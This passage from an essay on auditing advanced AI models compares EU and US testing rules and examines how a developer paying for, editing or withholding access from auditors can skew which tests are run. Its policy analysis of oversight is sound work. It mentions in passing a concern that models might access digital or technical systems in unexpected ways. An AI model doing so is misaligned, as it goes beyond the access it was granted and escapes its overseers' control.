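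Minimum tests don't need to be thorough. In the inspection game, suppose the auditor could split the money between a check that finds neglect in the first area 75% of the time and a lighter check that finds it in the second area 25% of the time. The expected harm would be 0.75 whichever area the developer neglected, the same as with random checks, and every model would have results in both areas. Whether the money can be split this way depends on the tests. A quick benchmark might find a quarter of the problems in an area, but an uplift trial cut to a quarter of its size would probably find almost none.

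### What current rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a minimum-coverage rule. Developers can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models, requires developers to always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Their testing must include open-ended tests. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. The code does not set a list of benchmarks, so someone still has to choose the tests for each risk.

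The American rules cover testing in less detail. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The deadlines were set in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

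None of these commitments specifies a test or an amount of testing, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that they set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could therefore meet both deadlines with an auditor who has hardly tested anything. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House statement does name one concern, saying the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

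A separate American framework covers voluntary government reviews of advanced models. The administration completed it by 1 August, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials would not say whether they would publish it. Secrecy might make it harder for developers to train models specifically for the reviews. But the administration planned to brief some companies on the framework, which would leave outsiders less informed than the developers under review.

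### Who sets the payoffs when the developer pays?

Disagreement over payoffs is harder to settle in an AI audit than in a hospital study, because the developer being audited may also choose and pay the auditor. The developer can influence the audit without influencing any test result, because the payoffs it prefers can determine which tests are worth buying.

Suppose the developer in the release example counts only half of the $200 million loss from a dangerous release. Test A is then worth $6.1 million to it. Test B, whose errors are independent of A's, adds only $0.79 million, so the developer would not pay $2 million for it. If the developer counted the whole loss, B would add $2.39 million and be worth buying.

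Declining payment removes some of this pressure but not all of it. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final version. Developers can also decide who gets to test their models. Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Even an unpaid auditor therefore has a reason to avoid tests that the developer dislikes.

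A regulator could set the payoffs, or at least the highest acceptable chance of danger, and assign auditors paid from a common fund. The developer would still pay for the audit, but could not reward an auditor for choosing convenient tests. A regulator might set poor payoffs too, but they would at least be public, so people who expect to be harmed could argue for different ones.

A fixed list of tests is another way to limit the developer's influence. It lets people compare models, spreads the cost of building each test over many uses, and stops developers from shopping for an auditor who would choose easier tests. It also protects an honest auditor, who can say that a test is compulsory. But developers can train towards the tests on a published list, much as hospitals learned to take advantage of the fixed list of diagnosis codes that Medicare used to set payments. The list may also go out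 of date within months.

An auditor with discretion can follow up odd behavior in a particular model, or add a test for a failure that appeared last week. But discretion is worth much less if the auditor depends on the developer's goodwill, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a test was left out for a good reason or to suit the developer. The case for a fixed list is therefore strongest where developers choose their own auditors, as they will under the White House accord. Even there, the list could set the areas to test and the minimum effort for each while keeping the questions private. The auditor could spend the rest of the budget freely, as long as the final report explained which tests were left out and why.
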